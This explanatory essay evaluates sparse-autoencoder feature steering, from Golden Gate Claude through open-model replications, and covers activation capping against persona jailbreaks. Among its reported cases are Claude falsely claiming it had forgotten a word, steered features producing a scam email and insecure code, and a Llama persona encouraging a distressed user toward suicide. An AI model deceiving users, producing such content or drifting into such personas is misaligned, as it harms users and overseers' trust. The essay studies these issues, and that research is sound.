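Adding multiples of v to the activations steers the model towards the concept. Templeton and colleagues compared this older method with their own in seven cases where steering with a feature had already worked, giving the older method only one or two examples of each concept. It did about as well in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. Both the choice of cases and the small number of examples favour features, and the researchers acknowledge that with more examples the older method might do as well or better. They think the main value of features is that an SAE can find concepts nobody had thought to look for. Golden Gate Claude does not illustrate this, since a famous bridge is a concept people could think to look for.

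### From the bridge to safety

The paper contains safety-related examples. With a feature for scam emails clamped to 10 times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. With a feature for insecure code clamped to 5 times its maximum, it introduced a security flaw into a short program. These examples show that the features affect behaviour, but the changes make the model worse, and a safety engineer wants to improve it.

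The closest thing to a safety application was a test in which the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had forgotten the word, which a model of this kind cannot do. When the researchers amplified a feature for openness and honesty, Claude gave an accurate answer instead. This result is encouraging but comes from a single prompt. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. Anthropic's announcement of the chatbot includes the phrase "with further research" but not this caveat.

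The bridge is also a much easier target for steering than deception is, because any mention of it counts as a success and the damage to the rest of the answer is part of the humor. Someone steering a model to be more honest would need to do so without changing unrelated abilities, such as its arithmetic or cooking advice.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about the paper more than two weeks before it appeared, and Mowshowitz reproduces them. Casper gave a 95% chance that the researchers would pick out features that looked interpretable and turn them up or down, and a 5% chance that they would attempt edits chosen without first looking at the features. He was right about both. He thought the paper relied on cherry-picked examples, and he was beginning to suspect "safety washing", meaning research whose main purpose is to look useful for safety.

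Mowshowitz thought this standard unreasonable for a paper that asked whether the technique worked at all on a large model. He reports that one of the authors assured him they had not cherry-picked, and he counts Anthropic's publication of 3,000 randomly chosen features as evidence for this. That sample is good evidence about what a typical feature responds to, but it doesn't help much with Casper's complaint about steering, because readers could see the text that activated a random feature but could not amplify the feature and see what happened.

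Anthropic later gave some developers a chance to steer Claude themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*, they could get access to a subset of Claude's features, with documentation and sample code. In return, Anthropic would ask them to share their projects and give feedback. Anthropic described the service as research not intended for production use, and reserved the right to change or withdraw it at any time.

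### The evaluation of October 2024

Five months after the demo, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), the kind of test that Casper had found missing. The paper starts with the Golden Gate Bridge example, one of those that had made steering look promising, and tests whether the technique is reliable, whether it damages the model's other abilities, and whether a feature's label predicts its effect.

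The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 of its features, most of them related to social bias or political views. They tested each feature at nine strengths, called steering factors, from −20 to 20, where a negative factor pushes the model away from the concept. At each setting, the model answered multiple-choice questions ten times. Two sets of questions tested its general and biomedical knowledge, a third, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), measured nine kinds of social bias, and another asked for opinions on abortion and immigration.

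Steering between about −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's knowledge. Outside that range, its accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was similar for all 29 features.

In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while amplifying a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, it used a mixture of "he" and "she". At a factor of 5, it chose "she" and explained that nursing had historically been a female profession. At 12, it went off topic and rambled about men in elementary teaching.

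If these factors are multiples of a feature's natural maximum, as the strengths in the May paper were, then that paper's bridge example, at 10, was at twice the upper limit of the usable range. The researchers did not test the bridge feature, and the model might have stayed usable at higher strengths with it than with the others. But the figures fit Jskf's complaint well, and they suggest that the strength that made the demo entertaining also left the model of little use for anything else.

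Within the usable range, amplification could change the model's answers substantially, and many features had roughly the effects their labels suggested. As the factor rose from −5 to 5, an anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a feature for left-wing politics reduced it by 47.

The problem was that the features also affected subjects they had no obvious connection with. The gender-bias feature raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% but its age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers increased them by only 3.9. Someone who relied on the labels to choose a feature for changing the model's answers about immigration would have picked the less effective one.

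This can happen because a feature is labeled by the text that activates it, and amplifying the feature may not make the model write more of the same. Amplifying a feature that responds to discussions of discrimination could make answers more discriminatory, less discriminatory, or just more likely to mention the subject. The bridge feature responded to text about the bridge and, when amplified, made the model write about it. Visitors who saw only that feature could easily have assumed that the others worked the same way.

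Predicting a feature's effect from its description was still a research problem two years later. In a May 2026 test published on Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, three features seemed to be about the colour blue. On closer inspection, one seemed to represent colour in general and another was connected with computer colour codes.

Two features did much better, one for neutrality and impartiality and the other for presenting multiple perspectives. Amplifying either tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in the BBQ test. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7% without making the model's answers less accurate, while the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy. This is the best evidence in the evaluation that steering could be useful in practice. An obvious alternative is to ask the model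 in the prompt to be impartial, but the researchers did not report testing that on these questions.

They did compare steering with prompting on abortion and immigration. For each subject, they wrote five prompts that told the model to hold views ranging from strong support for abortion rights or immigration to strong opposition. The table gives the percentages of conservative answers, rounded to whole numbers.

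| View in the prompt | Abortion prompt: anti-abortion answers | Abortion prompt: anti-immigration answers | Immigration prompt: anti-immigration answers | Immigration prompt: anti-abortion answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 13% | 41% | 6% | 39% |
| General support | 13% | 16% | 4% | 30% |
| Mixed | 47% | 34% | 24% | 51% |
| Caution or general opposition | 83% | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Strong opposition | 68% | 48% | 55% | 51% |

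Prompting was at least as powerful as steering in this comparison. The abortion prompts moved anti-abortion answers across a range of 70 percentage points, compared with 50 for the anti-abortion feature. But prompting was no more precise, since the same prompts also moved anti-immigration answers across a range of 35 points, more than the anti-abortion feature did. Oddly, the model gave fewer anti-abortion answers when the prompt told it to oppose abortion in all circumstances than when the prompt allowed exceptions.

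Durmus and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better. Their comparison cannot support a much stronger conclusion, because they used only five prompts per subject and did not try to match the strength of the prompts to that of the steering. Still, if the two methods perform about equally well, most people should use prompts, because anyone can write one in a minute, whereas steering with features requires access to the model's activations and an SAE, which takes a lot of compute to train.

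Anthropic listed other limits of the evaluation. It covered 29 features out of millions, multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation, and ten samples per question left the results fairly noisy. A larger SAE might also have produced features with fewer side effects. Anthropic concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes" in what a model writes.

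### Overselling, or an honest illustration

The October results suggest that "a precise, surgical change" was a poor choice of words. The phrase accurately describes the intervention, because the researchers changed the activations along one direction, by an amount they chose, and left everything else at that layer alone. But most readers would have taken it to describe the effect on the model as well, and that claim was wrong, or at least unproven. The sentence about safety-related features then implied that the same precision could be applied to deception. Anthropic had not systematically measured side effects when it made these claims. The announcement now has a note saying the demo is over, but it still contains the phrase.

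Anthropic labelled Golden Gate Claude a research demonstration and took it down after a day. The paper published that week included many cautions. When the company later tested the technique properly, it published results that made the demo look less impressive, including a comparison with prompting that it could easily have left out. Several people worked on both the paper and the evaluation, so this was largely researchers checking their own earlier work, and they did so within five months, which is quick for a scientific correction.

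The second reading seems closer to the truth. Golden Gate Claude was a fair demonstration that amplifying a feature can change what a model writes about, which the general public had probably never seen before. It gave people no basis for judging reliability or side effects, and Anthropic should not have implied in its announcement that it had settled those questions. In May, Anthropic could accurately have said, "We changed one thing inside the model, and we don't yet know what else that affects," without making the demonstration less fun.

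The correction could only help people who saw it, and the demo almost certainly reached far more people. The difference is hard to quantify. Plushcap, a site that tracks companies' blog posts, lists 169 points for the announcement on the technology forum Hacker News, but this measures interest on one forum, not how many people used the chatbot. The press coverage is better evidence. A week after the release, the podcast Hard Fork invited Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, to explain how the bridge experiment represented "a major breakthrough" in understanding language models (*Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check*, 2024). The October evaluation had line graphs of benchmark scores but no model for readers to try.

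## Attempts to repeat the Golden Gate result with open models

Outsiders who wanted to repeat the Golden Gate result had to use open models, whose weights anyone can download. The closest imitation came from David Louapre, who in November 2025 published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Eiffel Tower. He wanted to reconcile the success of SAE steering in the public Golden Gate demo with a large test from January 2025, which had ranked it among the worst ways to make a model bring up a chosen concept.

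### Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and SAEs that other researchers had trained on it. He searched Neuronpedia, a website for looking up features, and found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of 32. The feature's strength never rose above 4.77 in ordinary text.

He first steered with it by hand and found no single strength that suited both of two prompts. When he asked "Who are you?", the model answered as a large metal structure at strength 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When he asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

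A demonstration could have stopped there, with the two good answers as screenshots. Louapre went on to score the answers, using a method from the January test. A second language model reads each answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether the concept is present (c), whether the answer follows the instruction (i), and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

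3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. This happens when a helpful answer never mentions the tower, or when an enthusiastic page about the tower ignores the question. An answer with two 2s and a 1 gets 1.5.

Louapre ran 50 everyday instructions at a range of strengths. At low strengths the model answered normally. Within a narrow band above that, it mentioned the tower more often, but the other two scores fell abruptly. At higher strengths the mentions disappeared because the model was writing strings like "E E E E E".

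The best strength α was about half the typical length of the layer's activations x, which gives the rule of thumb α ≈ ½‖x‖. Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. The feature's direction d had length 1, so adding αd moved the activations by a distance of α. Even at the best strength, the model answered some instructions well and failed completely on others.

This rule may explain why Llama almost always broke down at strengths above 20. That puzzled Louapre, because Anthropic had used strengths of up to 10 times a feature's natural maximum, which here would mean about 48. Multiples of the maximum are a poor unit for comparing models. At its natural peak, the Eiffel Tower feature is about a third as long as a typical activation in Llama's layer 15. If the bridge feature's peak in Claude was only a twentieth of the typical length, ten times that peak would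 be half the typical length, which is the same relative strength that worked in Llama. Checking this would require measurements from inside Claude 3 Sonnet.

Louapre then tested the best steering strength on 400 instructions. For comparison, he gave the unsteered model a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, against 1.67 for the prompted model.

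The steered model's average overall score, 0.44, is much lower than its three separate averages would imply. An answer that scored exactly 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78 would get about 1.0 overall. Any answer with no zeros gets at least 1, so at least 56% of the steered answers must have had a zero somewhere, meaning they failed outright in some respect. By the same reasoning, at least 83% of the prompted answers had no zeros.

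Louapre improved on this by clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done, which increased mentions of the tower without worsening the other scores. He reduced the repetition by making the model's choice of words less random and penalising words it had already used. He also tried steering several features at once. He found 19 Eiffel Tower features in seven layers, kept eight from the middle layers, and used an optimisation program to look for the best combination of strengths. Fluency improved a little, mentions of the tower fell slightly, and the overall gain was marginal. He suspected that the features were redundant, or that the program had missed the best combination because the scores were noisy.

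*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results on a larger scale. Increasing the number of top-ranked features from 100 to 1,500 did not steadily improve steering, and some partly random selections worked better than the top-ranked ones.

Even after all these improvements, the one-paragraph instruction worked better, although Louapre thought the prompted model mentioned the tower as if only to meet a requirement.

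People who chatted with Eiffel Tower Llama could enjoy it anyway. The writer of the blog AI Weirdness asked it for April Fools' pranks, and it suggested putting a gold-painted replica of the London Eye or the Eiffel Tower beside a lift. It gave its own height as 50 metres, less than a sixth of the real tower's. Some answers were garbled and others were nearly normal. The writer had missed Golden Gate Claude's one day online, so could try only the imitation and could not verify the exchanges that people had posted from the original.

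### Five hundred concepts instead of one

The January test was *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing methods of controlling what a model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) drew the concepts from labels that language models had written for SAE features. They took 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, both open models from Google. For each concept they steered the model on ten instructions at 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to pick the best strength, and scored the answers to the other five.

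Wu and colleagues put rival methods through the same test. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which they invented, learns a steering direction from labelled examples. The difference of averages is the older steering method that Templeton and colleagues had compared with their features.

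| Method | Average overall score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

An average of 0.165 means that more than five in six of the answers steered with SAE features scored zero on at least one criterion. Prompting was also imperfect, but its average of 0.894 was more than five times as high.

In its paper, Anthropic had tried the difference of averages with only one or two examples of each concept. Wu and colleagues used 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it, and the method beat the SAE feature in about 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. That left little reason to train an SAE for a concept that somebody can already name.

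The labels are the weak point of this test. If a feature's label is wrong, the test measures how well the feature produces a concept it never represented. Automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas, and Wu and colleagues concede that this explains at least part of the poor score.

They tried to correct for this by using the example texts to find the feature that best recognised each concept. Given one text with the concept and one without, the originally labelled feature ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, and the newly chosen one about 92%. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

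### Why the bridge looked easier

Model size may help explain the gap between AxBench and Golden Gate Claude, since Claude 3 Sonnet was probably much larger than either Gemma model. AxBench only weakly supports this explanation, because the average score for SAE steering stayed at about 0.16 between the 2B and the 9B model, while the score for prompting rose from about 0.71 to 1.07.

A larger model seems to tolerate steering better in Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, steered a 70-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate and asked it about the Andromeda Galaxy. The style took over at a strength of about 0.5, and a scoring model still gave high marks at 1.4, a much wider usable range than Louapre found. But the answers became less accurate as the strength increased. At 0.6 most of the facts were correct, though the galaxy's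 size was wrong, and at 1.4 every one was false. Goodfire points out that the scoring model missed the errors because it wasn't asked to check facts. The three AxBench scores don't measure truth either, so a steered model that understates its own height by a factor of six could still get full marks.

A better-supported explanation is the choice of feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to words in the input from features that mainly affect the output. One feature in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer did not respond to the word "hair", but amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about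 a girl's messy hair.

They propose a test that takes little compute to find the useful kind. It amplifies a feature while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measures how much more probable the words associated with that feature become. Discarding features that failed the strictest version of this test raised the AxBench score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

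Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered scores with the ones Wu and colleagues had published (0.191 and 0.140). Their own unfiltered scores were already well above those, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. In a separate test across all layers, a much looser threshold removed about 60% of features. Someone planning a demonstration can choose a concept that works, as Anthropic was free to do, but someone who needs to control a particular behaviour can't drop it just because its feature is weak.

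Clamping is a less convincing explanation. It improved Louapre's results, but in AxBench it scored 0.088 on average, about half the score for adding. The gap was smaller in the larger Gemma model, and at one of its layers clamping scored 0.120 against 0.140 for adding, so the two findings may not conflict. Nobody has explained why clamping should help, though Louapre wondered whether other features counteract the steering, because the model sometimes wrote that it was the Eiffel Tower and then corrected itself. Clamping would override any such effect.

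The standard of success also differed, which probably matters as much as any difference inside the models. Golden Gate Claude never had to pass AxBench. Its answer about pretzels and fog delighted people, but a strict judge might have given it a zero for instruction following. Eiffel Tower Llama was also entertaining to use, yet it failed on most instructions before Louapre improved it. A score of 0.165 is therefore easier to reconcile with the public's enthusiasm than it looks, because the public saw one well-chosen concept and didn't mind when the model ignored the question.

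### Coffee, coffins and robins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated Anthropic's main steps and then looked for places where they failed. They also used Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs covering all 32 layers and about 32,000 features in each. They reproduced the basic result. When they amplified a coffee feature in layer 18 and prompted the model with "My favorite drink is", it continued with coffee instead of a margarita. Other features made it write sadly about summer or explain photosynthesis as a list.

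Ronge and colleagues report two kinds of failure. In the first, the feature's label was wrong. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also affected what the model wrote about exposure in photography.

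In other cases, the label looked reasonable but the effect was odd. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, the model named coffee at strength 5 but named tea first at 6 and 8, and its grammar began to deteriorate at 8. With a feature for pigeons and airborne topics, the model's example of a bird was an American robin instead of a hummingbird at strengths 2, 5 and 10.

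Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and steering in late layers often did very little. Whether a feature responded to a word also depended on context. A feature labelled as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, did not respond to "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". Layer 18 alone had five coffee features, and their labels did not reliably indicate which would respond to a given phrase.

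These examples have the same weakness as a hand-picked success, because they don't show how often steering fails. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Each example is also a single continuation of 70 tokens with one random seed, so the soccer answer may be an accident. When two sports are about equally likely, weak steering can change which one the model names for reasons unrelated to tennis. Repeating the test with twenty seeds would have shown whether that happened here. Ronge and colleagues reply that a safety technique shouldn't have failures this easy to find. That seems right, and it is a good argument against relying on steering for safety, but it doesn't establish how often steering fails.

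In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured one part of this fragility, how much the required strength varies between features. They amplified features related to refusal and recorded the lowest strength that made a model refuse 10 percentage points more often. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold at strengths from 2 to 10, and the other 12 did not reach it even at 20. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model and layer that Louapre used, all 300 features they tested reached it. But a 10-point rise in refusals is far easier to produce than a chatbot that mentions the Eiffel Tower in every answer.

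They also asked whether they could tell from the SAE alone which features would be hard to steer. Features in crowded regions, where many others point in similar directions, tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 in the best case and no stronger than −0.27 in Llama. That is enough to suggest which features to try first, but someone steering a model would still have to find the right strength by trial and error.

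### Other tools and other methods

Goodfire offered a tool called Auto Steer that chose features and strengths to match a goal the user typed, such as "be funny". In January 2025 an independent researcher spent a week comparing it with adding the goal to the prompt. The comparison used ten goals, 30 prompts for each goal, and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for behaviour and for coherence.

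Prompting did as well as Auto Steer or better on most goals and left coherence intact, while Auto Steer lowered it by about 0.6 points. When the researcher steered the model towards creativity and asked for a story about a magical forest, it kept repeating the word "ideas". Using both methods together changed the model's behaviour most, by about 0.4 points, but also reduced coherence. The researcher calls the numbers directional, which seems fair for a week's work. Still, the combined result suggests steering might be more useful alongside a prompt than in place of one.

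Other kinds of steering also work on some models and not others, so success with one model, like success with one concept, may not generalize. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods, none of which uses SAEs, on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, tries to make answers more truthful by comparing the model's predictions at different layers. Its original results covered only the first Llama family. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%, but it made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

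### Steering against a plain instruction

Several of these tests used the same scoring formula, so their results can be compared, though the concepts and scoring models differed.

| Test | SAE steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, average of four layers | 0.165 | 0.894 |
| Arad and colleagues: Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, strictest filter | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| Arad and colleagues: Gemma 2 9B, layer 31, strictest filter | 0.470 | 1.072 |
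| Eiffel Tower Llama, adding one feature, before the improvements | 0.44 | 1.67 |

Prompting scored about twice as high as steering even where steering did best. The comparison in the two middle rows probably favors steering, because the prompting scores in those rows come from AxBench and cover all the concepts, including those the filter removed.

The best case for steering so far is *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). Jørgensen and Hansen thought AxBench had been unfair to SAEs, and replaced the automatic labels with better ones. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active mainly on posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B then scored roughly 0.6, about the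 same as LoRA had in AxBench.

SAE steering still scored below prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". On the concept score alone, steering came close to prompting, so most of its disadvantage was in fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product. They also note that prompting has an advantage by design, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That explains why prompting scores higher, but it doesn't give users a reason to choose steering.

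Experiments with open models have confirmed the Golden Gate Claude finding that changing a single feature can change what a model writes about. People with no connection to Anthropic have now done this with several models and many concepts. The experiments did not show that steering is reliable or works better than a prompt, and where researchers measured those things, the results were mostly unfavorable. None of the experiments tested Claude 3 Sonnet itself, so the bridge feature may have been unusually good.

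### Steering as a test of a label

Outperforming prompts may also be the wrong goal for steering. Prompting can't show a researcher what a feature does. Asking a model to write about coffee shows that it can, but gives no evidence about feature 9463 in layer 18. Steering keeps the prompt fixed and changes only that feature, so a change in the answer is evidence of what the feature causes. Jørgensen and Hansen make this case for SAEs, and argue that such a test can catch a label that fits only the texts someone used to write it.

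The coffin example supports them. The feature failed as a way to control what the model said about coffee, but suppressing it worked very well as an experiment, because the switch to "casket" helped expose an incorrect, automatically generated label.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If amplifying the "primary" feature never makes a model write sensibly about primary schools, the label may still correctly describe what the feature detects. A positive result can also mislead, because steering one feature pushes the activations along similar features too. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 10 along one also moves the activations by 5 along the other. Khan and colleagues think this is why features with close neighbours need less strength, so a coffee feature with many close neighbours might owe part of its effect to them. A careful test would steer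 the neighbours separately and use the lowest strength that has an effect, well below the level that makes a chatbot entertaining.

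## Playgrounds for looking inside models: Goodfire, Neuronpedia and the tools of 2026

Steering neighbouring features one at a time takes an open model, an SAE and some programming. In September 2024 Goodfire removed most of that work by opening a website where anyone could chat with Llama 3 8B, see which features had contributed to an answer, and turn them up or down. Goodfire had retired it by February 2026. Many of the playgrounds still running are on the site Neuronpedia, and three from 2026 let visitors try techniques that Anthropic's researchers helped develop. Visitors try these techniques on open models such as Llama, but many of Anthropic's most striking results came from Claude, which visitors cannot look inside.

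### Goodfire's preview

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the website worked. Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 19 of the model, using activations from real chats, because features learned from ordinary web text worked less well in a chatbot. Claude labelled them. That still left far more features than anyone could scroll through, so the software had to pick some to show. For a given word in the model's answer, let s be the score the model gave that word minus the average score of all the words it could have written. The software estimated the contribution of each feature i as

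Σₜ ∂s/∂fᵢ(t)

where fᵢ(t) is the feature's strength at position t in the text. The derivative measures how much s would change if the feature became slightly stronger there. Visitors saw the features with the largest totals, changed one, and read the new answer.

Users could set a feature anywhere between its natural maximum and the negative of that maximum, a narrow range compared with Golden Gate Claude's. Louapre needed about 1.5 times the natural maximum for his Eiffel Tower feature in a closely related model, so Goodfire's limit may have kept the chatbot coherent but left some features too weak to notice. Goodfire found that some features worked reliably while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. Goodfire itself guessed that the weak ones were spread over several layers, so the SAE captured only part of them.

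Labels were also least reliable for the most influential features. Many of these were active on punctuation or on the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and Claude tended to label them as being about punctuation. A visitor who ignored a feature labelled as a full stop might have missed the one that set the tone of the whole reply.

Goodfire wanted people to learn what interpretability techniques "can and cannot do", and argued that they would really understand the technology only by using it. The preview served that aim fairly well, since visitors could discover for themselves which features didn't work. But Goodfire had filtered out many harmful features, which were available to safety researchers on request. That was a sensible precaution, though it removed much of what a visitor would need to judge steering as a safety tool. Goodfire also used the announcement to invite people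 to join the waiting list for a developer product.

The announcement is still online, with a note that Goodfire has retired the interface and the API (the connection that lets other people's programs use a service). Without them, the announcement's claims about Llama 3 are much harder to check.

### Neuronpedia

Decode, the organisation that runs Neuronpedia, also maintains SAELens, a software library for training SAEs (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Neuronpedia mostly hosts other people's research. For example, Google DeepMind trained SAEs and similar networks on its Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia has a searchable page for each of the more than 64 million resulting features.

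A feature's page typically shows its label and the texts on which the feature is most active. A researcher who doubts the label can type in new text and see how strongly the feature responds to each word. Near misses are the most useful texts to try. For a feature labelled "references to coffee", these could include a sentence about an espresso that never uses the word "coffee" and a sentence about a coffin. Within seconds, the coffin sentence would have exposed the mislabelled feature that Ronge and colleagues found. Passing a few such tests doesn't prove a label right, but it is better evidence than the list of top texts, because the labelling model has usually already processed texts like those.

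Nobody can do this for all 64 million features, because at one minute each it would take one person about 120 years of working nonstop. Most labels on the site are therefore best read as guesses, though each one is quick to test.

Neuronpedia released its code and 4 terabytes of data publicly on 31 March 2025, according to the list of posts in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. Anyone can now run a copy, so a tool on Neuronpedia could outlive the organisation, which Goodfire's preview did not do. Neuronpedia first collaborated with Anthropic that June, on a tool for tracing how features influence one another.

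### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot normally answers as a helpful assistant, but it can play other characters, and people exploit this by asking it to play one who would help with a crime. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model has moved from its usual character. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

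The researchers wrote prompts for 275 roles, such as a jester, an oracle and a ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They used a judge model to discard answers in which the model had not really taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role. The Assistant Axis, v, is the average activations when the model answers as itself minus the average over all the roles. This is the older difference-of-averages method, which doesn't use an SAE. With v scaled to length 1, the model's position on the axis at any moment is h·v, where h is the list of activations. A high value means the model is close to its usual character.

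Activation capping stops that position from falling below a chosen floor, τ:

h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) · v

Suppose a model has two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the floor is 4. Activations of (5, 3) have a position of 5.4 along v, so the rule leaves them unchanged. Activations of (1, 2) have a position of 2.2, so the rule adds 1.8 times v, which gives (2.08, 3.44) and raises the position to 4. Golden Gate Claude's clamp instead forced one feature to the same very large value on every word.

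Capping may act more often than Anthropic suggested when it called the method a "light-touch intervention" that acts only when activations drift beyond the normal range. The floor that worked best was close to the average position of ordinary Assistant answers. If positions are spread evenly around that average, about half of ordinary answers would fall below the floor and receive a small push. In Llama, the push also has to be applied in sixteen of the 80 layers (56 to 71), because Lu and colleagues found that a useful effect required capping several layers at once.

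The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask for a character willing to cause harm. Without capping, they succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's post. A 60% cut from those starting rates would still let between a quarter and about a third of the attacks succeed. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on tests of this kind, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is.

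Scores held steady on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few rose. This is impressive compared with the damage that feature steering did to Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama. But none of the four tests covers fiction or role-play, where a rule that keeps a model to a professional manner seems most likely to do harm.

### Two Llamas side by side

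The public can try capping on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models in the paper. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) page shows the default and capped models in two columns and marks each one's position on a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". Visitors can choose a ready-made conversation about isolation, sycophancy or tax fraud, or start a free chat.

The isolation example resembles a case study from the research. A simulated user in distress talks to Llama, which gradually presents itself as the user's romantic companion and finally encourages thoughts of suicide. The capped model, given the same user messages, does not. Anthropic warns vulnerable people not to view the conversation. The example shows only that drift can end this badly and that capping can prevent it in at least one case. Lu and colleagues had checked their chosen setting against their case studies, so it is unsurprising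 that the setting works here.

Free chat is a fairer test. Chanin and colleagues invited readers to attack the capped model and share the results, conceding that "it's not unbreakable of course". Anyone who finds a jailbreak that works in both columns has found a limit of capping that the ready-made examples could not show. Long chats are harder to interpret because the two models give different replies to the first message. The visitor's next message then continues two different conversations, and a later difference may come as much from that history as from the capping.

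A visitor who watches the marker move towards "Role-Play" could also mistake the scale for a measure of danger. In Qwen, the model's position after one turn correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (between 0.39 and 0.52), which accounts for at most about 27% of the variation. Angel and demon personas sit about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gives worse advice.

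The demo describes the capped column as "better at maintaining 'assistant-like' behavior" before the visitor types anything. Hiding the labels until the visitor had judged both answers would make it a stronger test and would not be much harder to build. A third column, showing the default model with a plain instruction to stay professional whatever the user asks, would help even more. Given the earlier results comparing prompting with other kinds of steering, a sceptic would want to see that comparison first.

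### From activations to sentences and back

In May 2026 Anthropic and Neuronpedia released a playground for a more ambitious technique, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It turns a model's activations into short explanations in English, for example, that the model is planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", whereas an SAE gives researchers a list of numbered features to interpret.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two adapted copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives one list of activations, h, at the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to work out the original activations, producing ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that make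 ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The usual score is the share of variation that survives the round trip:

1 − average‖h − ĥ‖² / average‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average list of activations, so a reconstructor that returned the average regardless of the explanation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for Claude scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

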